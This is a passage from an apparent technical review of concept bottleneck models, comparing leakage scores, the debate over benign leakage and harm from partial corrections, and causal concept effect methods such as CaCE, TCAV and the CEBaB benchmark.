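The ECBM looks nearly perfect because, until a user intervenes, it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. It was even more accurate when Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without teaching it any concepts. The scores correctly describe its concept values, but the model doesn't use them for this prediction. The CBM's result is misleading in the other direction. Its concept values contain some extra information, but on this concept set its accuracy stayed the same when the researchers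 replaced the values with rounded versions, so its label predictor didn't use that information.

### Agreement with interventions

In the largest comparison, Parisini and colleagues trained between 60 and 90 soft and logit CBMs on each dataset with different values of λ, then correlated each leakage score with the intervention score, which they used as the independent criterion. The two real datasets are CUB and HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts.

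| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic table, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
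| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL did better than oracle impurity on all eight datasets, and its correlation was statistically significant on each. ICL did better on five datasets and slightly worse on three, so Parisini and colleagues overstate its results when they say that both new scores systematically outperform the oracle score. ICL is the more comparable of the two to the oracle score, since both are meant to detect information shared between concepts. Most of the new approach's advantage therefore seems to come from measuring information about the task label, which the oracle score ignores.

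Noise explains some of the remaining gap. Random error in a score weakens its correlations. If only half of a score's variance is real, a true correlation of 0.7 shows up as about 0.5. The method also draws simulated values from the spread of each score's repeated evaluations, which penalizes scores that vary between evaluations. This penalty is fair when judging a score that will be computed once, but less fair when judging what the score would measure if averaged over many runs.

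The models in each group also differ mainly in λ. Lowering λ tends to increase leakage and worsen both concept accuracy and the response to corrections, so any measure that follows λ would show some correlation. The table would be more convincing with a column for concept AUC. The equal-accuracy pairs partly address this objection, but there are only three of them, and they were picked because their intervention curves differed.

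The more serious difficulty is that CTL is judged by its correlation with intervention performance, which Parisini and colleagues themselves call a coarse indicator that often misses leakage. A perfect leakage score would differ from intervention performance whenever a leak does no harm, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such cases matter in practice. Among the two-coin models, the leaky encoder with a sensible label predictor has an intervention score of 0, and the oddly scaled model has a score of 0.5 with no leakage. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that CTL predicts trouble under full correction, but weaker evidence that it measures leakage accurately. Even on CUB, a correlation of 0.72 leaves about half of the variation in intervention scores unexplained, and the correlation on HAM10K leaves about three quarters unexplained.

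Verghese and colleagues also point out that people will normally correct only a few concepts, not all of them. They found that training a model to do well after full correction doesn't reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. The intervention score measures performance only after full correction, so its ranking of models may not match how well they work for someone who fixes two or three values. A useful further test would be to correlate CTL with the largest drop in performance during partial correction.

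Intervention scores are not a valid yardstick for leakage in CEMs, as Parisini and colleagues acknowledge, because a CEM with severe leakage can have an intervention score of zero. Their own scores can't be applied directly to CEMs either. The bias of a mutual-information estimate depends on the number of dimensions, so it is unsafe to subtract an estimate for a binary concept from one for a 16-dimensional vector. For CEMs they therefore drop the baseline and compare the normalised information I(vector; y)/H(y) between models. This quantity closely followed task accuracy, while concept accuracy did not.

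Applying CTL and ICL to a CEM's visible probabilities would give false reassurance about leakage. As λ rose, both scores fell for these probabilities, even though the vectors that the label predictor receives contained increasing information about other concepts.

### Leakage scores in multimodal models

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models that take both text and images as input. It introduces f-CBM, which adds an estimate of CTL to the training loss. The loss squares the difference in mutual information without the cut-off at zero, so it also penalises a concept value that carries too little information about the label. f-CBM also replaces the linear layer that predicts the label with a layer of flexible curves, one for each concept and class.

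The main test case is N24News, a set of news articles with photographs, sorted into sports, music, food and technology. It has 195 concepts, such as "athletic performance". The paper compares f-CBM with an independently trained CBM, a label-free CBM, and CT-CBM, which uses a side channel during training. For the last column, the researchers replaced predicted concept values with the reference values one after another.

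| Model | Task accuracy | CTL | ICL | Effect of corrections on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97.3% | 0.027 | 0.004 | rises, levels off, then falls slightly |
| Label-free | 98.1% | 0.388 | 0.130 | almost none |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | 0.136 | falls |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 0.005 | rises consistently |

The two models with low leakage gained from corrections and the two with high leakage did not, which agrees with Parisini and colleagues. The match is only rough, since the label-free model and CT-CBM have almost the same scores but responded differently. The four models also differ in several other ways, so the table can't show that leakage caused the difference. The low CTL of f-CBM is expected because training minimised it. Its response to corrections is better evidence, since the loss did not target that directly.

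Adding the leakage loss lowered CTL on N24News from 0.279 to 0.075 and task accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. ICL also fell substantially, although the loss contains no term for it. Within the jointly trained models, concepts with more task leakage also tended to have more interconcept leakage, so the two scores may often reflect the same fault. If so, low scores on both are weaker evidence of low leakage than two independent checks would be.

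The "athletic performance" concept illustrates these numbers. Early in training, the concept's values were highest for sports, as they should be, but they also formed separate groups for food, music and technology, where athletic performance should hardly differ. Later in training, these three groups nearly merged. Part of this change may come from ordinary concept learning, because the paper compares early and late stages of the same training run.

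Two entries in the published results need checking. The independent CBM has identical figures for all four measures on N24News and DBpedia, a text dataset. On AG News, its CTL rises from 0.028 to 0.922 with a larger backbone, while its ICL stays at about 0.004. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because concept values that almost determine the label would normally share a lot of information with one another.

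The reference values on N24News are not human labels either, but similarity scores from two other pretrained models, which compare the text of a concept with the article or photograph. CTL then measures only the information about the label beyond what these scores already contain, so a concept layer could reproduce the scores' information about the label exactly and still have a CTL of zero.

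## Whether a representation with extra information can still be a good one

The leakage and impurity scores penalize any information beyond the true concept value. Espinosa Zarlenga argues, however, that a model with too few annotated concepts needs extra information and can use it without harm. If that is right, a high leakage score does not always indicate a poor representation.

### The case against leakage

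A CBM is supposed to let its user trace an answer to the concept values that produced it. Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage breaks this link, using the example of a cancer model that sees only a local biopsy. If the value for "tumour grade" also encodes signs that the cancer has spread, a clinician who reads the concept layer cannot see what is driving the recommendation. If the clinician corrects the grade, the correction also overwrites the hidden signs, so the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade. Parisini and colleagues add that leakage can make it easier for an attacker to plant a backdoor.

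Almudévar and colleagues make the same two objections and propose a remedy. Their *minimal CBM* has a penalty that pulls each concept's representation toward a fixed target, 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent":

penalty = γ · (representation − target)²

Any variation that the concept doesn't explain adds to the penalty, and a larger γ removes more of that variation. On CUB with twelve groups of concepts, the strongest penalty lowered task accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5% and concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%. On Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes, Almudévar and colleagues withheld concepts that the task needed, and the penalty lowered task accuracy from 100% to 30.1%. They say that this drop in accuracy should not count against the model, since it shows that the predictions rely less on hidden information.

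They also found that ordinary CBMs keep information that is useless for the task. On Shapes3D, an ordinary CBM's representations removed about 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation. Orientation has no bearing on the label, so this leakage can't be justified by saying the task needs the extra information. The penalty eliminated it completely.

### Why a model might need the extra information

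Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but denies that it always does. If the concept set is incomplete, a model that uses only the true concepts can't be as accurate as one that uses the whole input. The label predictor needs some extra information to match that accuracy.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much accuracy is at stake. Its experiments kept 22 of the 112 concepts in CUB and 9 of the 85 in AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs.

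| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Their model, with 20 unlabelled units | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The AwA2 results support the argument well. Even perfect knowledge of the nine concepts gives only 76.2% accuracy, and the model with unlabelled units does much better. On CUB, however, the true concepts give 84.9%, so missing concepts explain only about 15 points of the hard CBM's shortfall from 100%. The other 37 points come from wrong concept values, though better detectors might not recover all of them because the species-level labels include details that some photographs don't show. Much of the unlabelled units' contribution on CUB therefore comes from compensating for poor detection, which is a weaker reason to accept leakage than missing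 annotations are.

Espinosa Zarlenga also says that when the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to conflate the prediction with the true label. A hard CBM's prediction depends only on its visible concept values, so those values explain the prediction even when it is wrong, though they can't explain why the correct label is correct.

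### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. In both, the representation of concept i has two parts: a concept-aligned part c̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a residual part Rᵢ, which it does not change. In a hybrid model, c̄ᵢ is the concept's value, and the unlabelled units are the residual part for every concept. R stands for all the residual parts together.

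*Sufficiency* means that the residual supplies everything about the label that the input contains and the concepts lack:

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

*Localisation* means that what a concept contributes to predicting the label is found in the part that an intervention changes:

I(y; c̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, the other representations) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | the other concepts)

If the model also stored the concept's contribution somewhere else, the left side would be too small, and a correction might have little effect.

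The leaky two-coin model fails the second condition, localisation. Its label is c1 OR c2, so the true c1 gives someone who already knows c2 an average of 0.5 bits more about the label. The model's value for concept 1 adds 0 bits to its value for concept 2, because the leaky value for concept 2 already reveals both coins. Localisation requires these two quantities to match, as they do in the clean model, where both are 0.5 bits. Both models satisfy sufficiency trivially, since the coins determine the label and leave nothing for a residual to supply.

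To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures task error with all concepts corrected:

full-correction loss = average of task loss(f(g(x) with every concept set to its true value), y)

The rest of the layer stays as the encoder produced it. With cross-entropy and the best possible label predictor, this loss equals

H(y | c, R) = H(y | c) − I(y; R | c)

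The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(y; R | c), which sufficiency requires to be large. Independent training is the extreme case, in which the label predictor receives only true concepts. The random corrections used to train CEMs have a similar effect.

The derivation assumes localisation without proving it. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation tends to follow anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the true value of a concept is always supplied in the same place, using it there is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its units with the true concept values when computing the full-correction loss. The units came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, and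 correcting them improved the network's answers.

### The evidence on CUB

In the main test, which used CUB with 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga compared a hybrid model with an independently trained CBM. The hybrid model had 500 unlabelled units, which gave it ample room to bypass the concepts, while the CBM should have very little leakage.

| | Hybrid, with the full-correction loss | Independent CBM |
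|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

Large hybrids hardly responded to corrections without the new loss. Adding the loss made their accuracy rise as more concepts were corrected, and after all 22 corrections it was higher than the independent CBM's. This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always makes a model unresponsive to a user's corrections.

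Marcou and colleagues found the same pattern in a different design, although the result is not fully independent because Espinosa Zarlenga was a co-author. With 500 unlabelled units and no full-correction loss, correcting concepts barely changed task accuracy. With the loss, correction raised accuracy strongly whether the model had 20 or 500 such units. Concept AUC, which measures how well the models detect concepts, was similar with and without the loss, so it would not have revealed the difference.

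The extra information also has to remain after the concept values are corrected. On AwA2 with nine concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga trained joint soft CBMs, which can store extra information only in the concept values. With the full-correction loss, they started out more accurate than independent CBMs, but their accuracy fell as corrections overwrote those values. Hybrids and CEMs store the information where interventions don't delete it.

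### What similar weights can show

A model can respond well to corrections and still reach most of its answers in some other way. To check this, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the linear label predictors of the two CUB models by counting, for each species, how many of their five most heavily weighted units the models shared.

| Compared with an independent CBM | Average overlap, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Another independent CBM, trained from a different random start | 4.45 |
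| Hybrid with the full-correction loss | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without it | 2.01 |

The hybrid has 522 units to choose from, so five picked at random would overlap by only 0.05 on average. The full-correction loss led the label predictor to give heavy weights to concepts, mostly the same ones that an independent model favours. The result also held for lists of other lengths.

This is weaker evidence about the model's reasons, because the overlap ignores everything outside the top five, and the 500 unlabelled units can have a large combined effect. Suppose five concepts have weights of 2 and every unlabelled unit has a weight of 0.1. If all the unlabelled units are at 1, they add 50 to a species' score, while the five concepts add at most 10. The size of a weight also means little without the range of its unit, since an unlabelled unit may take much larger values than a concept probability, which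 can't exceed 1.

The accuracies suggest that the reasons differ. The independent model misclassifies 52.4% of the birds, and the hybrid's accuracy is 25.7 points higher, so the hybrid must classify at least 49% of those misclassified birds correctly. The two models detect the concepts about equally well and give the heaviest weights to nearly the same ones, so the difference must come largely from information that the concept labels don't describe.

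Debot and Marra measure this reliance directly by replacing the side channel and calculating the share of answers that stay the same, which they call the *sidechannel independence score* (SIS). They point out that a model can rely heavily on its concepts, and so respond well to corrections, while its side channel still determines many answers. In their experiments, models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient.

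Nobody has reported an SIS for the CUB hybrid, but its accuracy suggests an upper limit. If the hybrid would be no more accurate than the independent CBM when using its concepts alone, switching off its unlabelled units would change at least 25.7% of its answers, so its SIS would be at most about 74%.

Debot and Marra also inspected weights, in a linear model that predicts from a photograph whether a person is young. When they trained it for accuracy alone, many of the largest weights belonged to unlabelled units. When they penalised reliance on these units (the side channel), the largest weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%. They also summed the weights for the concepts and for the unlabelled units, so that the combined effect of many small weights would not be missed.

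Espinosa Zarlenga calls most claims that leakage harms interpretability unfalsifiable because they don't define interpretability. That is a fair complaint about some of them, but whether a user can trace an answer to visible concepts is testable, and SIS is one such test. A leaky model can still give a useful partial explanation, as Espinosa Zarlenga says, but its user should know how often the unexplained part decides the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't try to refute the safety objections, such as the risk that hidden information includes misleading correlations, arguing that they apply to neural networks in general.

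### Correct values that make the answer worse

Verghese and colleagues ask whether sufficiency and localisation are enough to make corrections safe. The group includes Espinosa Zarlenga and also Christopher Banerji, a co-author of Parisini and colleagues, so it brings together people from both sides of the dispute. They define the *harm* of correcting a set S of concepts as

harm(S) = average task loss after correcting S − average task loss before any correction

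A positive value means the corrections made the predictions worse. *Endpoint harm* is the harm after correcting all concepts, and *partial harm* is the harm after correcting only some, which is more common in practice.

Their theorem states that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly does. In the proof, an annotated concept c and an unannotated concept u are independent fair coin flips, and the label is y = c + b·u, with b greater than 1. The encoder's value ĉ for c is wrong with a small probability p. The residual z records only whether ĉ and u differ (1 if they do, 0 if they don't), so the label predictor has to compare z with ĉ to recover u.

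Suppose b = 10, c = 1 and u = 0, so the label is 1, but the encoder wrongly outputs ĉ = 0.

| | Concept value | z | Recovered u | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 100 |

The correction fixes c but leaves z unchanged. The label predictor now compares z with a different value and gets u wrong, which causes a much larger error. The average squared error over all inputs rises from p to b²·p, so the harm is (b² − 1)·p. If the encoder is wrong 1% of the time, z supplies 0.92 of the 1 bit that the concept lacks, and the harm is 0.99. Raising b increases the harm without limit and changes neither condition.

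The theorem is correct, but the harm can grow without limit only because the label can take ever larger values. If b stays fixed, the harm shrinks to zero as the encoder improves. Measuring accuracy would show no harm in this model, because whenever ĉ is wrong, the prediction is wrong both before and after the correction.

Espinosa Zarlenga had also said that the two conditions can't guarantee good responses to corrections, because those responses also depend on the label predictor. The full-correction loss would discourage this arrangement, because the loss is high when z records a difference and would be zero if z stored u itself. The theorem therefore shows that a model can meet both conditions and still be unsafe to correct. Experiments are needed to determine whether training with the loss makes a model safe to correct.

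Another possible remedy is to update the residual when a concept changes. In the design of Marcou and colleagues, the encoder predicts how strongly each unlabelled unit varies with each concept for a given input. For one concept and one unit, the update is

new unit score = old unit score + (covariance / variance of the concept score) · (corrected concept score − predicted concept score)

In principle, this could fix the small model above by changing z along with ĉ. But Marcou and colleagues report average accuracy under random corrections, which can rise steadily even if some sequences of corrections make predictions worse.

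### Harm on the way to full correction

The full-correction loss covers only the case where every concept has been corrected, but a user could correct any of the 2^k subsets of k concepts. The swapped two-coin model, which reports each coin as the other and computes their OR, has 100% accuracy over all four rows with no corrections, 75% after one, and 100% after both, whichever concept the user corrects first. For example, if only c2 is 1, the layer reads (1, 0). Correcting concept 1 gives (0, 0) and a wrong answer, and correcting concept 2 as well gives (0, 1) and the right answer again.

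This model's concepts-task leakage, interconcept leakage and intervention scores are all zero, so partial harm exposes a fault that they don't detect. It therefore doesn't prove leakage as those scores define it, since any two wrong values whose effects cancel out can cause partial harm.

To prevent such harm, Verghese and colleagues add a *monotonicity loss*, which penalises each correction that raises the task loss:

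monotonicity loss = average over S and i of max(0, task loss after correcting S and i − task loss after correcting S)

Here S is a set of concepts already corrected, and i is the next concept to correct. Training uses a small sample of these correction steps at a time because there are far too many to check them all. The penalty can change the label predictor and the residual but not the concept values, so the model can't reduce the penalty by distorting its concept predictions.

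They tested it on CUB with concept labels for individual photographs. They chose 80 sets of 50 concepts and trained three hybrid models with 32 unlabelled units on each set. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. An order counts as harmful if the average loss rises above its starting level at any intermediate point.

| | Neither loss | Full-correction loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
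| Average endpoint harm | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | not stated |
| Average of the largest partial harm | not stated | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful orders | not stated | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Task accuracy | 77.94% | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.146 |

With the full-correction loss, correcting all the concepts no longer did harm on average, but 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a point that was worse than making no correction. Adding the monotonicity loss cut this to 51.4%. Both versions predicted concepts slightly less well than the model with neither loss.

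The harms are very small differences in cross-entropy. A harm of 0.0054 is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species from 60% to 59.7%, and the endpoint harm without either loss is equivalent to lowering it from 60% to 58.8%. An order counts as harmful if the loss rises by more than 0.00000001, so the figure of 91.2% measures how common harm is but gives almost no information about how serious it is. A small average could still hide serious cases. For example, halving the probability of the correct species for 0.8% of the photographs, with no change for the rest, would also give an average harm of about 0.0054. Reporting how many answers change from right to wrong would help distinguish small, widespread harms from rare, serious ones.

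On CUB, harm was more common where the concepts left more of the label unexplained, whether measured by endpoint harm, the largest partial harm or the share of harmful orders. In a simulation with five annotated concepts, where Verghese and colleagues could check all 120 orders, giving the unannotated concepts more influence on the label raised endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders but not the largest partial harm. Espinosa Zarlenga's case for leakage is strongest when the concepts leave much of the label unexplained, which is thus also when corrections most need checking.

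### What this means for leakage scores

A score that treats all extra information as a defect measures how much of it there is, but the harm depends more on where it is stored and how the label predictor uses it. The concepts-task leakage score measures extra information only in the concept values, so it would penalise a soft CBM that stores extra information there but could give a good score to a hybrid that stores the same information in 500 separate units. The hybrid may well respond better to corrections, but its predictions are no easier to trace to the concepts.

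The usual check for an incomplete concept set also helps to interpret a high leakage score. If the true concepts predict the label as well as the whole input does, as in the two-coin model, the leakage makes up for no missing information and is hard to defend. If they don't, removing the leakage will reduce accuracy, so it matters how often the extra information determines the prediction and whether partial corrections do harm. SIS and partial harm measure these for hybrid models. Benign leakage has no practical score because the mutual-information terms in its definition are hard to estimate for large representations, and Espinosa Zarlenga lists such a score among the field's remaining needs.

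The remaining disagreement is about what the model is for. A doctor who has to justify a treatment from the listed concepts may prefer the less accurate model because its answers depend only on those concepts. A birdwatcher who wants to identify the right species and can correct an occasional mistake has little reason to give up 26 points of accuracy.

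## Causal effect estimates

Causal effect estimates compare a model's outputs on two inputs that differ in one concept and, ideally, in nothing else. For example, a user who sees that a bird classifier relied on "black wings" will expect a different or less confident answer for the same bird with wings of another colour, and the comparison tests that expectation.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, showed with a simple experiment why correlations can't replace causal effect estimates. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each bar was red or green, and 90% of the horizontal bars were red, compared with 10% of the vertical ones. A program drew the images, so they could redraw any bar in the other colour without changing its position or width. The network gave the same answer for both versions, so colour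 had no effect on its answers. TCAV, a method based on correlations, still gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. When colour and orientation were unrelated in the data, the causal effect and the TCAV score were both zero.

The way TCAV works helps to explain the wrong score. It fits a linear classifier that separates the activations of inputs with the concept from those of inputs without it, and takes the direction v that points from "absent" to "present". As Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, write it, the score is

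TCAV = share of inputs for which (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations) · v > 0

Suppose a layer has one unit for orientation and one for colour, and the score for "vertical" is three times the orientation unit. Most green bars are vertical, so the direction fitted to separate green from red may lean slightly towards vertical, with 0.1 on the orientation unit and 0.995 on the colour unit. The dot product of the gradient and this direction is 3 · 0.1 + 0 · 0.995 = 0.3 for every image, so TCAV is 1.0 even though the score does not depend on colour. TCAV counts only the signs of these products, so this slight lean gives the same result as a score that depends entirely on colour.

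Comparing the classifier's average outputs for green and red bars also fails to measure the effect of colour. A perfect classifier that ignores colour still answers "vertical" for 90% of the green bars and 10% of the red ones, a difference of 0.8.

### The definition

Goyal and colleagues treat concepts as causes of an image, and the image as the cause of the model's output. The *causal concept effect* (CaCE) of a yes-or-no concept C on a model f is

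CaCE = average of f(image) under do(C = 1) − average of f(image) under do(C = 0)

The *do-operator* denotes setting C to a given value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and generating the image accordingly. This is different from selecting images in which C already equals 1, because those images may also differ from the rest in other ways. For example, when most green bars are vertical, selecting images of green bars yields mostly vertical ones, but changing a bar's color to green doesn't change its orientation.

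The definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail for mutually exclusive concepts. A bird's wings can't stop being black without becoming another colour, and the effect may depend on which colour. For such concepts, they compare pairs of values, such as black and brown.

The *individual causal concept effect* (ICaCE) applies to a single input x:

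ICaCE = f(x with the concept changed to c′) − f(x)

Opposite effects can cancel in an average. Suppose a model answers 1 when exactly one of two fair coins, c1 and c2, is 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing c1 from 0 to 1 raises the answer from 0 to 1 if c2 is 0, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if c2 is 1. The CaCE is zero, although the change reverses every answer. Averaging the absolute individual effects gives 1. The zero for the coloured bars arose because the network's answer stayed the same within each pair, not because opposite effects cancelled.

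Bjøru and colleagues use a measure that also avoids this problem, the *probability of sufficiency*. It is the chance that adding a concept would produce the answer of interest, calculated only over inputs where the concept is absent and the model gives a different answer. For c1 in the "exactly one" model, the only such input has both coins at 0. Setting c1 to 1 changes the answer to 1, so the probability of sufficiency is 1.

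### Changing the input or changing the slot

One can change a concept in a CBM's input and rerun the whole model, or overwrite the concept's *slot*, the place in the concept layer that holds its value, and rerun only the label predictor. Koh and colleagues studied overwriting slots. A slot effect is any change in the output that this overwriting causes, while the intervention gain measures only whether corrections make answers more accurate.

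The two kinds of change give different results in the leaky two-coin model, which answers 1 when the value for concept 1 exceeds 0.10.

| Average effect of changing 0 to 1 | Leaky model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| c1 in the input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c1 in its slot | 1 | 0.5 |
| c2 in the input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c2 in its slot | 0 | 0.5 |

The leaky model always outputs 1 when c2 is 1 in the input, and outputs 1 half of the time when c2 is 0, so the effect of c2 is 0.5. The slot effects are 1 for concept 1 and 0 for concept 2 because the model's label predictor uses only the value for concept 1.

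Input effects measure what the model as a whole responds to. They are the same for any two models that give the same answers, so they can't distinguish the leaky model from the clean one. Slot effects measure what the label predictor uses. Comparing the two kinds of effect shows whether a concept influences the answer through its own slot. In the leaky model, c2 affects the answer only through the slot for concept 1, so that slot's effect is too large.

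Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measured slot effects on CUB. For each photograph, they set one concept at a time to "absent" and recorded how far the output moved. They then calculated the share of the total movement that came from concepts labelled present. In a CBM with 97.7% concept accuracy, that share was only 41.6%. The other 58.4% came from concepts labelled absent, whose values should have been close to zero already.

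Leakage can produce this pattern. In the leaky model, the absent concept accounts for the entire effect when only c2 is 1. But leakage may not explain all of the result on CUB. An error rate of 2.3% means two or three wrong values per photograph, and the effect of removing a concept that the encoder wrongly marked as present also counts towards the absent group. Rountree and colleagues' proposed model reached 91.3%, but a high share is partly a result of its design, which pushes absent concepts towards a zero vector that contributes nothing.

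Their other experiments support the view that slot effects measure something separate from the usual scores. On an aircraft-control task with four concepts, such as "climb" and "dive", mislabelling 10% of the training data lowered the share carried by present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy barely changed. A model with a perfect DCI disentanglement score had a share of 47.6%, about what it would be if the effects were spread evenly over the four concepts. But for this task, the estimator records how far a slot moves the output when a *different* concept changes, so a high share doesn't show that each slot carries only its own concept.

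### Controlled images and generated images

Measuring an input effect exactly requires control over how the data are generated. Goyal and colleagues had this control for the bars dataset and for a second dataset, in which they pasted an object at a fixed size and position onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. For ordinary photographs, they proposed a *conditional variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that learns to generate images from a class label, a concept label and a random code for everything else.

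Two methods use a generative model to estimate the causal concept effect (CaCE). *Dec-CaCE* generates two images from the same random code and class label but with different concept values, and compares the classifier's outputs on them. *EncDec-CaCE* starts from a real image, infers its code, and generates a version with the concept reversed. It can therefore estimate the effect for particular images, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

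The table compares both estimates with the true effect. The "difference of averages" is the average output for images with the concept minus the average for images without it.

| Classes and concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Difference of averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical bars; red | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
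| Horizontal or vertical bars; red | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Horizontal or vertical bars; red | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bathroom or shower; pasted object | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Bathroom or shower; pasted object | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Bathroom or shower; pasted object | 99%, 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

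The network did use colour once the correlation was nearly perfect, so a sound measure should be large in those cases and zero where the network ignored colour. Dec-CaCE met this requirement, with errors of at most 0.06. EncDec-CaCE captured only about half of the effect in two rows and almost none in the third, possibly because the code inferred from a real image still contains the colour, so changing the label only partly changes the image. On coloured handwritten digits, both versions were within about 8% of the true value.

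The exact causal effect is not known for photographs of real faces, so Goyal and colleagues used StarGAN, a more realistic image generator, to produce a reference estimate of the effect of blonde hair on a classifier of men and women. In the most biased dataset, the estimate was 0.523 with StarGAN, 0.513 with EncDec-CaCE and 0.585 with Dec-CaCE. The close match is weaker support for EncDec-CaCE than it looks, because the StarGAN estimate, like EncDec-CaCE, compares real images with altered versions of them.

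A generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, a VAE used to add a bicycle to an image may add a car too, and the estimated effect of bicycles will then include the effect of cars. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The class label, treated as a concept, should have a large effect, and a random dummy concept should have none. On the digits, the label's effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and the dummy concept's was 0.003.

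These checks barely test for confounding, since a random concept is unrelated to everything else in the data. A harder check uses a concept that correlates with the class but that the classifier is known to ignore. The first row of the table is a mild version of this check, and both VAE estimates passed it.

### Reviews edited by people

For text, people can write the changed version. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change one of four aspects of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise). A worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint, or remove every mention of it, and leave the rest of the review alone. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five workers labelled each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the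 majority label for the edited aspect matched the label the editor intended.

These ratings make it possible to compare a concept's effect on people with its effect on a model, which can rarely be done with images. Changing the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT language model's by 1.90. For noise, the increases were 0.72 and 0.75. The model's ratings rose more than people's for service (1.42 compared with 0.98) and ambiance (1.27 compared with 0.93), perhaps because good service and good food go together in the reviews it was trained on.

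CEBaB was built mainly to test explanation methods. Each method predicts how an edit will change the model's output, and the *ICaCE error* is the average distance between the predicted and actual changes. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of "bad" and "good" by (−0.4, +0.4).

| Predicted change | Cosine distance (direction only) | Difference in length (size only) | L2 distance (both) |
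|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, +0.2) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| (+0.4, −0.4) | 2 | 0 | 1.13 |

The very simple baseline predicts the effect of changing the food to negative by finding another review with negative food and the same labels for the other aspects. It then subtracts the model's output on the original review from its output on the second review. None of the six explanation methods, which included TCAV and ConceptSHAP, clearly beat this baseline. INLP, which removes a concept from the model's internal representation, matched it on direction. S-Learner, which fits a simple model from the concept labels to the explained model's output, also reached the best result on one of the distances.

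The comparison somewhat favored the baseline and S-Learner, which had access to the concept's new value and to predicted labels for every aspect. TCAV and ConceptSHAP had neither, and INLP can estimate only the effect of removing a concept, not of changing praise to criticism. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who uses such scores to explain what influences a model's output, because using a different person's review predicted the effects at least as well.

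Methods that use concept labels to adjust for confounding also need all the relevant labels. Suppose good food adds 1.8 stars to a model's rating and good service adds 1.0, but service is unlabelled. If service improves by 0.6 on average when food does, a linear fit estimates food's effect as 1.8 + 0.6 · 1.0 = 2.4. *MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) tested this on CEBaB by hiding some aspects. With BERT, S-Learner's average L2 error was 1.10 with one aspect hidden and 1.29 with two, compared with 0.99 and 1.02 for the paper's own method.

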